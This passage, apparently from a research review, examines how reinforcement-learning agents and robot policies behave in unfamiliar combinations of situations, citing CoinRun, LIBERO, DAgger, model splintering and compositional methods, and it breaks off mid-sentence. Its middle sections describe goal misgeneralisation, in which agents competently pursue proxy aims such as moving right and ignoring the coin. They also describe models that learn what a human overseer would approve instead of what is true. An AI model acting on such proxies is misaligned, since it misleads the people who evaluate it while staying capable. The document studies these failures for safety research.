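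To show that the changed games were playable, Witty and colleagues trained other agents directly on them. These agents reached 77 per cent of the normal reward with filled segments and 90 per cent with changed starting positions. With some enemies removed, however, even the agent trained on that version reached only 14 per cent, so a low score there is only weak evidence of poor generalisation.

The original network also overestimated its future reward in the changed games, but its errors in the normal game were small and went in both directions. Training for longer slightly reduced its ability to cope with changes. Starting each training game with 50 random actions nearly doubled the reward in all the edited versions.

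*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested agents only from states that another agent had reached while performing well. This avoids the possible objection that normal play never produces a board with a segment already filled in at the start. The researchers trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots, ten for each combination of robot and algorithm. Each agent produced 200 runs, and the researchers took five states from each of the best 100. Another agent then took over from one of these states. It failed if the simulator ended the run, for example because the robot had fallen over.

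The table gives average failure rates for two of the algorithms, SAC and PPO. In each case, the other agents had trained with the same algorithm from a different random start.

| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, other agents' states | PPO, own states | PPO, other agents' states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
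| Ant (four legs) | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

In the humanoid test, ten PPO agents failed on average 3.9 per cent of the time when restarted from the middle of their own good runs, and 81.6 per cent of the time when started from other agents' states. The abstract wrongly presents these averages as one agent's results, and the 3.9 per cent as its failure rate in regular tests. Restarting agents from their own runs gives a more useful comparison than regular tests would, because both figures use the same states and only the agent in control differs.

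Lan and colleagues watched the humanoids to see why they fell. Each agent held the robot's upper body in its own fixed posture, so an agent taking over from another had to change the posture without losing balance. The other agents' postures may include joint angles outside the agent's usual range, so the test probably mixes new values with new combinations of familiar ones. The low failure rates for Ant also show that unpractised states do not always cause failure. Ant has four legs and is hard to topple, which gives an agent time to return to its own way of running.

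The researchers then changed the training so that SAC agents often started from states in their own past, especially states from which they now predicted little reward. With the same amount of simulated experience, the humanoids' failure rate when started from other SAC agents' states fell from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent. The original failures therefore came from a lack of practice rather than a limit of the algorithm. But the retrained agents had never practised from other agents' states either. Once their practice was varied enough, their skill extended beyond the situations they had practised, which contradicts the strict version of the view.

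### How small mistakes grow in imitation

An agent that imitates recorded human behaviour has a related problem. The recordings contain only situations that the expert got into, and an expert driver rarely gets into trouble. Suppose the agent steers slightly wrong and the car drifts towards the kerb. The expert was never that close to it, so the recordings contain no examples of how to get back. The agent is more likely to make another mistake there, which may take the car even further from the recorded situations.

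Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. π* is the expert's policy, π is the imitator's, and ε is the imitator's error rate in situations the expert visits. The chance that the imitator makes a first mistake within T steps is at most Tε. After that, it may be in situations the expert never visited, where ε no longer applies, so in the worst case each of the remaining steps, at most T, costs 1. Multiplying the maximum probability of a mistake, Tε, by the maximum cost after it, T, gives T²ε.

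With one error in 10,000 decisions, the bound on the extra cost is 1 for a task of 100 decisions and 100 for a task of 1,000. If mistakes had no after-effects, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.1. The bound describes the worst case, and on many tasks the extra cost is lower. But Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the number of decisions.

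Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), changes where the training situations come from. The imitator first learns from the expert's recordings as usual. Then it acts by itself, and the expert labels the situations it got into with the right action. These examples join the data set, the imitator trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

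J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve in the situations collected over N rounds, and O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right away. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows roughly in proportion to T, but if it cannot recover, u can be as large as T and the cost can again grow quadratically.

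Ross and colleagues tested this in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, an imitator trained only on a human's laps kept falling off the track, and training on more laps did not help because they were all very similar. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck right against an obstacle because the recordings contained no examples of getting free. Mario and the obstacle were both familiar, but not at that distance. DAgger's later rounds included such positions, and the imitator learned to get past them.

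DAgger only adds situations that the imitator gets into during training. It would teach a car how to recover from drifting towards the kerb, but not what to do behind a truck carrying traffic lights, unless the car met such a truck during training.

### Larger and more recent agents

These experiments used simple policies, each trained on one narrow task, so one could argue that nobody should have expected more of them. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Amidar idea on a larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested several kinds of agent on 17 Atari games and about 30 changed versions, most of them easier than the original. For example, the player in Freeway has to get a chicken across a road, and in one changed version all the cars stand still. Every type of agent scored lower on the changed versions overall. In a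 study with 128 people on 15 of the games, the human players adapted far better.

In Pong, an agent can do worse when the game becomes easier. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and earlier work had found that agents use the paddle's position to judge where the ball is. In the changed version, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. A person would hardly notice, but the agent loses the feature it was relying on. During training, the game had repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. This randomness can weaken habits tied to the agent's own path through the game, but it does not remove the link between ball and paddle, which is part of the opponent's program.

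Most of these agents still used the image-processing network of the original 2015 DQN. IMPALA, which had a more complex network, also lost points but stayed above human level on average. Blüml and colleagues conclude that network design matters more than the learning algorithm, which gives the reply some support.

Robot control offers a better test of this view, because many recent policies build on large networks already trained on images and text. These vision-language-action models take in camera images and a written instruction, and output the robot's movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* and *LIBERO-Plus*, both from 2025, changed those tasks in controlled ways.

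*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that success rates above 90 per cent nearly collapsed when objects were moved or the task changed slightly, even when the new test only recombined components from training. The model π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time with moved objects in one group of tasks, while two other models never did. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), success fell from 95 to below 30 per cent after modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position. The models also tended to ignore their written instructions, which a network can learn to do without penalty wherever the scene alone identifies the task.

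A year later, the results are more mixed. A policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75 per cent on the standard tasks and 80.03 per cent on the 10,030 variants from *LIBERO-Plus*, without extra training. It succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with new lighting or backgrounds, but only 61 per cent with new starting positions for the robot. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven policies in 93,800 runs. Two with the same standard score of 95 per cent differed by almost 8 percentage points under changed conditions, so the standard score does not show how far a policy's skill extends.

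*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the hardware, such as the camera mounting, the table height or how strongly the arm responds to commands. The average success rate of nine recent models fell from 93 per cent to 77 per cent under moderate changes and 51 per cent under the most severe ones. Training on altered images did not help with faults that leave the image unchanged. The toy cars had the same difficulty with delay, which changed the right command without changing the view.

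Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence against the view in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*. They used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks to train a 27-billion-parameter language model that reasons in writing before each movement. Given a new task in a familiar scene, the model succeeded in 57.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 0.75 per cent for π0.5, which had learned from demonstrations of the standard tasks. It also completed 60 per cent of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled in training, up from none before the training.

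A policy whose skill ended with its practised tasks could not do this. Practice still mattered, since the model succeeded in 74.4 per cent of episodes on the standard tasks. Its advantage over π0.5 is also smaller than the most striking figures suggest. Across four kinds of change, including the new tasks, the new model scored 62.1 per cent overall and π0.5 scored 53.3. If these are plain averages, π0.5 did better on the other three kinds taken together (swapped positions, reworded instructions and restyled objects), with about 71 per cent to the new model's 64. Tang and colleagues took the π0.5 figures from earlier publications, and the two models differ in training method as well as in their use of written reasoning, so the comparison cannot show which difference enabled the new model to carry out tasks it had not practised.

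## The view that skill persists while the aim goes wrong

A rival view is that an agent facing a new combination of features may act skilfully but pursue the wrong goal. This failure is less visible than that of a robot that falls over outside the situations it has practised. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it, called goal misgeneralisation, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

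### How training can leave the aim open

Suppose that in every level of a video game a coin lies at the far right, and an agent earns a reward for collecting it. "Collect the coin" and "reach the right end" are different aims, but in these levels a policy that achieves one always achieves the other, so the reward doesn't favor either. Which aim the agent learns depends on the features its network and training algorithm pick up most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy for the intended aim when the proxy uses simpler features or brings more frequent feedback.

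Perfectly accurate training data do not remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what a human engineer would say about it. The two predictions differ only when someone writes code that fools the engineer.

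A few counterexamples may not be enough either, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves. If the total reward for each level lies between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy reduces reward, then the average reward of a policy that always pursues the proxy is at most α below that of the best policy. Training that can stop at any policy within ε of the best one may therefore stop at the proxy policy if α is no larger than ε. For example, if pursuing the proxy reduces reward in one level in 1,000, the average loss is at most 0.001, well within a tolerance of 0.01.

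The theorem shows that this can happen but does not establish how often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. Current versions of this method reduced goal misgeneralisation in their experiments but did not always prevent it.

### CoinRun, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the coin experiment in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. They trained it on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still competently reached the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. It missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have had a small influence.

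An agent heading for "the right end" might be aiming for the wall or simply moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right". The training method, PPO, also trains a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic learned a different proxy than the policy did, though both learned from the same rewards. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

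Moving right could be just a habit, so "aim" may be too strong a word for it. A second experiment supports the word better. The researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still found its way to the corner. The mazes varied, so no fixed series of moves would have taken it there.

In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped it earn rewards. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent treated collecting keys as an aim in itself. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless, and occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in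 its inventory display.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. The maze agent, by contrast, kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around that corner during training.

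Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to distinguish a wrong aim from a lack of skill. It compares how well the agent's path is predicted by an attempt to reach some location and by a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. On a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. But the researchers scripted these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. For CoinRun and the mazes, the claim that the agent has an aim still depends on people interpreting its behaviour.

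### The deciding feature may not have a name

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. The agent seemed to have learned the colour of its goal rather than its shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined this result with more than 1,000 agents. They noticed that shrinking the image for the network made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so the 89 per cent may partly reflect what the agent could see. After they corrected this in a simpler maze, most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line.

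A digital image stores red, green and blue in separate channels, and yellow is red plus green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agents had learned to find the goal through particular colour channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. An agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line, so the channel explains much, but not all, of the behaviour.

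The 512 agents trained to reach a white line differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Testing a handful of agents could easily miss such a case.

### How earlier training shapes later aims

Training often has several stages, and an aim from an early stage may survive the later ones. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* by training agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 trained on one goal and 96 on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, testing each of 276 object pairs 100 times. Some objects had colours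 or shapes the agents had never seen.

The choices were fairly consistent, though nothing in training had rewarded consistent choices between two objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict which object an agent would choose in pairs they had left out of the calculation. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object 89.73 per cent of the time.

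Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. The two studies used different networks and images, so there may be no general rule about which feature matters more. Aims from the first stage also persisted through the second, and features the agent already valued slowed the learning of new ones.

Brown and Young explain these patterns using a small model with ten adjustable numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is a weighted sum of these numbers, and training on a goal raises the numbers for its features until the goal's value reaches a target. The table shows a simplified version in which all features are equally easy to learn, every number starts at 0 and the target is 1.

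| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

When the second stage begins, a black cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is a cross. Training adds only another 0.5, split equally between "black" and "cross", so "black" ends up at half the value it would have had without the first stage. "Red" keeps its old value. A red cross is now worth 1.25 and a black cross 1, so the agent would choose the red cross more often, even though its latest training rewarded only the black one.

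The real model, fitted only to agents with one training stage, also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably matters less than the simplified example suggests. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence. They argue that many similar sequences make up for this, but random seeds affected the results in the earlier maze study, which is a reason for caution about any single agent.

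### When the features behind a label come apart

In these experiments, "the goal" stood for several features at once, such as a colour and a shape. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, sees this as a case of a much broader problem he calls model splintering. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) define it in *CoinRun* as a change in conditions so large that once-valid concepts stop being valid. In his view, a label is shorthand for a set of correlated features, and it becomes ambiguous when those features stop occurring together.

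One of his examples is a machine that sorts two kinds of object. "Rubes" are red, smooth, dark cubes, and "bleggs" are blue, furred eggs that glow. Suppose the machine counts rubes with the formula

R = α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the weights add up to 1. Every rube then scores 1 and every blegg scores 0, whatever the individual weights are. Even the weights −1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5 work perfectly, although they count redness as evidence against a rube. A red, furred, glowing egg would score 1 if only colour counted, 0 if only shape counted, and −1 with the odd weights. Perfect results in training do not even show that the machine uses a feature in the right direction.

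The same can happen to human concepts. "Honour" once combined reputation, chastity, keeping promises and a readiness for revenge, and people who valued all of these did not readily know which to keep when they no longer went together. Armstrong therefore distinguishes cases where an AI system lacks information about what people want from cases where people have not decided what they want. More human feedback can resolve the first kind but may not resolve the second.

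Armstrong defines splintering as a step from one model of the world to a more detailed one, in which an old concept has several possible meanings. This is not quite the same as being out of distribution. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs is out of distribution when it is shown a white cat, but its features need not change. It returns an answer without representing that "cat" could now mean two things.

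### A blue door and a red window

In another of Armstrong's examples, an agent has learned to go through a maze to a red door, the only red object there. It then enters a maze where the only door is blue and the only red object is a window. Its training fits three aims equally well: reaching a red door, reaching any door and reaching anything red. The new maze has no red door, so the first aim gives no guidance. The second would lead the agent to the blue door, and the third would lead it to the window.

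Armstrong's answer is that the agent should visit both, in an order that depends on the layout and on how likely each aim is. Suppose the door is a steps away, the window is b steps away and the two are c steps apart. If p is the probability that the right aim is "any door", the expected number of steps to the right object is

door first: a + (1 − p)·c

window first: b + p·c

With a = 10, b = 4, c = 8 and p = 0.7, going to the door first takes 12.4 steps on average and going to the window first takes 9.6, so the agent should start with the window even though the door is more likely to be right. It should start with the door only if p is above 0.875.

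The episode may continue after both visits. In training it always ended when the agent reached the red door, so the agent could not learn whether the reward was for reaching the door or for staying there. Once it has visited both objects, only the possible aims that reward staying can affect what it should do next. It should stay indefinitely by whichever object is more likely to be the right one, or alternate between them if staying brings diminishing returns. If it could ask which aim was intended, it should be willing to give up some reward for the answer.

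Visiting both objects is a good compromise only because neither visit does harm or prevents the other. It also requires an agent that keeps track of several possible aims. The agent in the yellow-gem experiment did not do this, and went to whichever object its network steered it towards.

### Generating possible aims and choosing among them

Armstrong proposes that an agent should generate the plausible extensions of its goal, notice when they conflict, and then choose among them or act conservatively. He calls this way of extending concepts "concept extrapolation". Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on CoinRun with ACE, the company's proprietary algorithm.

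The agent first trained with the coin always on the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. From this exploration, the algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the right end and getting the coin. The researchers describe showing a person one typical image for each function and letting them pick the correct one. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps in levels where the coin had been moved, using the chosen function as its reward.

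In a test on 50,000 other levels, this agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time, compared with 59.13 per cent for an ordinary trained agent and 55.50 per cent for a simple routine of random rightward moves. A "prudent" agent, which pursued the average of the two candidate rewards without a human choosing between them, got it 65.42 per cent of the time.

The reported "more than four-fold improvement" compares the margins by which the two trained agents beat the simple routine, 16.20 and 3.63 percentage points. The ACE agent collected about a fifth more coins than the other trained agent, and still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. The paper also claims to use no new reward information, but choosing between two reward functions provides a small amount. Because the ACE agent had practised in the changed levels before the test, the result does not show how it would act the first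 time it met a moved coin.

Generating the right candidate aims is probably the hardest part. A person can only choose from the aims the algorithm lists. CoinRun is an easy case with two candidates, but on a real road there may be far more. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot see how it found the right pair.

### Whether aim and competence fail together

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished in 2018 between benign failures, in which an agent stops acting capably, and malign ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended aim. If every failure outside training were benign, goal misgeneralisation would not occur. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes roughly that all such failures are benign, and calls this the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture". According to the conjecture,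 if a situation is too unfamiliar for an agent trained on a well-chosen objective to be aligned there, the agent will not act intelligently there either.

The conjecture rephrases a passage in which Christiano argues that training can make a part of a network intelligent only if that part is active during training. A malign failure would therefore have to use parts that training had exercised, under conditions that make them behave badly. This still allows competent failures. In CoinRun, the agent constantly used its ability to jump and dodge during training, and that ability kept working after the coin moved. The post also raises the possibility that some components of a network stay within their familiar range when the agent as a whole does not.

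One commenter in the thread firmly rejects the conjecture. The commenter accepts that any working machinery in the network must already be active in training and does much the same thing afterwards, but argues that this does not keep the machinery directed at the same goal. A second reply cites the experiments on goal misgeneralisation, with the caveat that they use toy environments. Another commenter adds that the abstractions that alignment depends on may break down sooner than those that capabilities depend on.

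The experiments refute the conjecture as a general rule, since an agent that dodges enemies on its way past the coin is acting capably. They also suggest when the conjecture might hold, because what persists after a change seems to depend on what varied in training. CoinRun's training varied the obstacles across 100,000 levels but never the coin's position relative to the end, so the agent learned a robust skill and an ambiguous aim. The Amidar agents trained from a single fixed start, and they lost the skill itself when the start changed.

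The conjecture is especially doubtful for new combinations of familiar features. Each feature is still familiar, so the skills for handling it may keep working even when the features no longer indicate the same aim. It is more plausible when many features take new values at once. Agents with the same training can also fail differently. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave agents trained to reach a yellow line a choice between a blue line and a yellow gem, some became worse at navigating while others did not.

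Evidence from language models gives the conjecture some indirect support. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias, while one whose wrong answers vary has variance too. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". In tests that included science questions and programming tasks, it increased as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. The researchers expect future systems' failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

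These tests varied task difficulty, whereas moving the coin separated two aims that had always coincided in training. A model that makes erratic mistakes on hard programming tasks could still consistently pursue the wrong aim on an easy task, as the CoinRun agent did.

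## The view that training can prepare an agent for new combinations

In the coin and humanoid experiments, what an agent could still do after a change depended largely on what had varied in its training. Designers may therefore be able to prepare an agent for combinations it has never encountered. They could build the network so that it learns about each feature separately and can recombine what it has learned. They could also put many more combinations into the training data, so that the agent later encounters fewer new ones.

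### Filling in a missing cell

In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) work out when a classifier, which recognises features rather than choosing actions, can handle new combinations of them. Their running example uses photographs labelled by bird (waterbird or landbird) and background (water or land). The training data include every combination except waterbirds on land, so an ordinary classifier learns that this combination has a probability of zero.

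Their method, CRM, assumes that each feature contributes separately to how likely an image is. It gives every feature value an "energy", a number that is low when the image fits that value well. In an additive energy model, these numbers simply add up:

p(x | z₁, z₂) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − E₂(x, z₂)) / Z(z₁, z₂)

Here p is the probability density of image x when the bird is z₁ and the background is z₂, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that one photograph has an energy of 1 for "waterbird", 4 for "landbird", 3 for "water" and 0.5 for "land". The totals are then:

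| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | 4 | 1.5 (not in training) |
| **Landbird** | 7 | 4.5 |

The other three totals give the missing one, which is 4 + 4.5 − 7 = 1.5. Subtracting the total for a landbird on water cancels "landbird" and "water" and leaves "waterbird" and "land". If the four constants Z are equal, the photograph fits a waterbird on land best, even though the training data contain no such picture.

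The main theorem generalises this calculation. Suppose the true probabilities have the additive form, and a model of the same form matches them for every combination in the training data. The model then also matches them for every combination that is a weighted sum of training combinations, where the weights can be negative but must sum to 1. Mahajan and colleagues call this set the discrete affine hull, and they show that the guarantee cannot extend beyond it.

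With two features, a drawing shows which cells the theorem covers. Draw a dot for each row and each column, and join a row to a column if the training data include the cell where they meet. The theorem covers a missing cell if a path of lines leads from its row to its column. Take three roads and three speeds:

| | 50 km/h | 90 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Town street** | usual speed | | |
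| **Country road** | behind a tractor | usual speed | |
| **Motorway** | | in heavy traffic | usual speed |

If every car drives at the usual speed for its road, the data fill only the diagonal. No path then connects a road to any other speed, so the theorem covers no new combinations. The tractor and the heavy traffic add two cells, which connect every road to every speed. The theorem then covers all four empty cells, including 130 km/h on a town street. If the additive assumption holds, recordings of slow driving on fast roads could therefore help a network recognise fast driving on slow roads.

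CRM trains in two steps. The network first learns to recognise the combinations in the data, with a separate correction term for each. CRM then treats all possible combinations as equally likely and calculates the correction terms for the new ones by averaging over the training examples.

To test this, Mahajan and colleagues removed one combination at a time from standard data sets and measured accuracy on the combination the classifier handled worst. On bird photographs, this accuracy averaged 43.0 per cent with ordinary training, 75.5 with the best competing method in their main comparison and 78.7 with CRM. On portraits of celebrities, the figures were 39.0, 67.8 and 81.8 per cent. Without the second step, which recalculates the correction terms, CRM's result on the birds fell to 55.7 per cent. The gain was much less clear on NICO++, which has 360 combinations. CRM reached 40.3 per cent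 there, with a standard error of 4.3, compared with 36.7 for the best competitor.

The method also needs someone to label every relevant feature in the training data. That is feasible for birds and backgrounds, but labeling driving data requires knowing in advance which features will matter.

### Features that multiply

Recognising that a car is going fast in a sharp bend does not tell an agent how to steer. An agent that adds up separate lessons about speed and about bends can get the answer badly wrong, because the sideways acceleration in a bend is v²/r, which depends on both. In metres per second squared:

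| | Gentle bend (radius 200 m) | Sharp bend (radius 50 m) |
|---|---|---|
| **10 m/s** | 0.5 | 2 |
| **20 m/s** | 2 | 8 |

An agent that knew three of these cells and filled in the fourth by addition would expect 2 + 2 − 0.5 = 3.5. The true value is 8, close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road.

An agent can still recombine what it has learned about each feature when the features interact. Multiplying instead of adding gives 2 × 2 / 0.5 = 8, which is correct. This amounts to adding logarithms. A designer can build the right rule into the network if they know how speed and curvature combine, but may build in the wrong one if they guess.

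Some interactions are harder to correct for. Suppose a car skids once in 1,000 runs in each of the three familiar cells. An additive energy model would predict the same rate in the fourth cell, because neither the higher speed nor the sharper bend changed the rate alone. The real rate at 8 m/s² would be far higher, because skidding depends on crossing a threshold that the car never came near in the other three cells.

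### A familiar anchor plus a familiar difference

*Compositional Conservatism* (Song, Lee and Kim, 2024) applies a rule based on products to agents that learn only from recorded data. Its method, COCOA, splits the current state s into an anchor s̃, which resembles the recorded states, and a difference Δs = s − s̃. If the recorded speeds stop at 130 km/h and the car is doing 150, the anchor might be 120 and the difference 30. The recordings contain driving at 120 and many pairs of states that lie 30 apart, so COCOA has turned a new value into a new combination of two familiar parts.

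One network turns the difference into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the anchor. COCOA multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products:

action = φ₁(Δs) · φ₂(s̃)

A small extra network then adjusts the result. If the right action is a sum of a few such products, the pairs of anchor and difference seen in training determine the answers for the other pairs, as three cells determined the 8 above. Otherwise the agent may get a new pair wrong even though both parts are familiar, and splitting 150 into 120 and 30 gives it no information about how tyres behave at 150.

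Finding an anchor by comparing the current state with every recorded state at every step would take too long. COCOA therefore trains a network to predict the previous state from an action and the state it led to. Starting from recorded states, COCOA uses this network to take imaginary steps backwards, away from the data. In forward order, these steps lead from unfamiliar states to familiar ones, and an additional policy learns to imitate them. When the agent acts, this policy takes a few imaginary steps from the current state, and the state it reaches becomes the anchor.

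Song and colleagues added COCOA to four existing learning methods and tested them on simulated robots that run, hop and walk. On a scale where 100 roughly corresponds to an expert, the methods' average scores rose from 61.6 to 64.0, from 77.0 to 77.3, from 67.2 to 70.1 and from 70.6 to 74.8. The gains are small, and the method that rose by 0.3 points improved on only three of its nine tasks. The choice of anchor matters more. When they replaced the learned search with a simple comparison of 30 random recorded states, the first method scored 48.4, compared with 61.6 without COCOA.

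These tests show some benefit in the states that a robot drifts into during ordinary tasks. This is indirect evidence about new combinations, because the tests did not deliberately put the robots in new situations.

### Letting a flexible network learn how parts combine

Duan and colleagues use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, instead of prescribing a rule for combining parts. The model starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until they form a plausible sequence of future states and actions. It also receives a list of the elements present, such as which vehicles are cars and which are bicycles. The agent carries out the first action in the sequence and then plans again.

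For the roundabout with mixed traffic, the model learned from 320,000 successful runs by two expert agents, one trained among cars and one among bicycles. Duan and colleagues compared it with behaviour cloning, which directly imitates the experts' actions, and with PPO, which learned by trial and error in the same simulator. Because the diffusion model was much larger than the standard versions of these two, Duan and colleagues also trained larger ones. The results in the table are all from mixed traffic, averaged over three random seeds.

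| Agent | Adjustable numbers | Crashes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.08 million | 37.7 | 7.50 |
| Behaviour cloning, large | 13.9 million | 37.3 | 7.71 |
| PPO | 0.15 million | 36.0 | 8.19 |
| PPO, large | 27.8 million | 31.7 | 8.43 |
| Diffusion model | 13.5 million | 20.0 | 8.81 |

The diffusion model crashed far less often than a PPO agent with twice as many parameters, so size is not the main explanation. The list of vehicles is not the main explanation either, because crashes rose only from 19.7 to 24.3 when Duan and colleagues gave the model a random list instead of the correct one.

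CRM's theorem would not cover any of these mixtures, because no weighted sum of "all cars" and "all bicycles" gives a mixture. The diffusion model may have handled them by applying what it learned about a bicycle in one position to bicycles in other positions, an ability the theorem does not assume.

The researchers also used StarCraft, a combat game in which small teams fight computer-controlled opponents. Agents trained in teams made up of one of three unit types, each with different strengths, and then played in mixed teams. The success rate of PPO teams fell from 63 to 42 per cent with three units a side, and from 58 to 26 per cent with five. (The first fall is given as 50 per cent in the main text, but the detailed results show a fall of a third.) When a diffusion model controlled one unit, mixed teams won 49 per cent of the time with three units and 32 per cent with five. The gain with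 five units is within the margin of error, and replacing more than one PPO agent made the teams worse.

Duan and colleagues conclude that handling new combinations requires a more expressive policy, one that can represent more varied behaviour, rather than wider exploration. They reason that an agent in a simulator with only cars or only bicycles will never encounter a mixture, however long it explores. That is true, but none of their runs widened exploration, so the experiments do not test the claim. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a well-trained diffusion model has a nonzero probability of generating a new combination. This guarantee is weak because, as they concede, the probability may be extremely close to zero when the combination is far from the training examples.

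The argument against exploration does not apply to changing the simulator so that mixtures occur. StarCraft results from the same paper offer some support for this change. When PPO teams trained with random mixtures and then played in teams of a single type, their success rate fell by only 6 and 10 percentage points, instead of 21 and 32. This test was also easier, because random teams sometimes consist of a single type.

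### How many combinations are enough?

Even when there are too many combinations to train on them all, the training data can include every pair of values. That is enough if trouble comes from particular pairs, such as a high speed on a narrow street. Five features with ten values each allow 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations but only 1,000 pairs, since there are ten ways to choose two of the five features and 100 pairs of values for each choice, and every training case contains ten of these pairs.

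With five features of ten values each, at least 100 cases are needed to include every pair of values from different features, because any two features have 100 pairs between them. A set of 121 cases is enough, and it can be built by numbering each feature's values from 0 to 9 and letting two numbers, a and b, each run from 0 to 10. For each choice of a and b, the five features take the remainders of a, b, a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b after division by 11. A remainder of 10 can be replaced by any value. These cases include every pair but make up only about 0.12 per cent of the 100,000 possible combinations.

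Meeting every pair once may expose a pair that an agent cannot handle, but it doesn't show how much of the right action is due to each pair. The number of cases needed for that depends on how the features interact:

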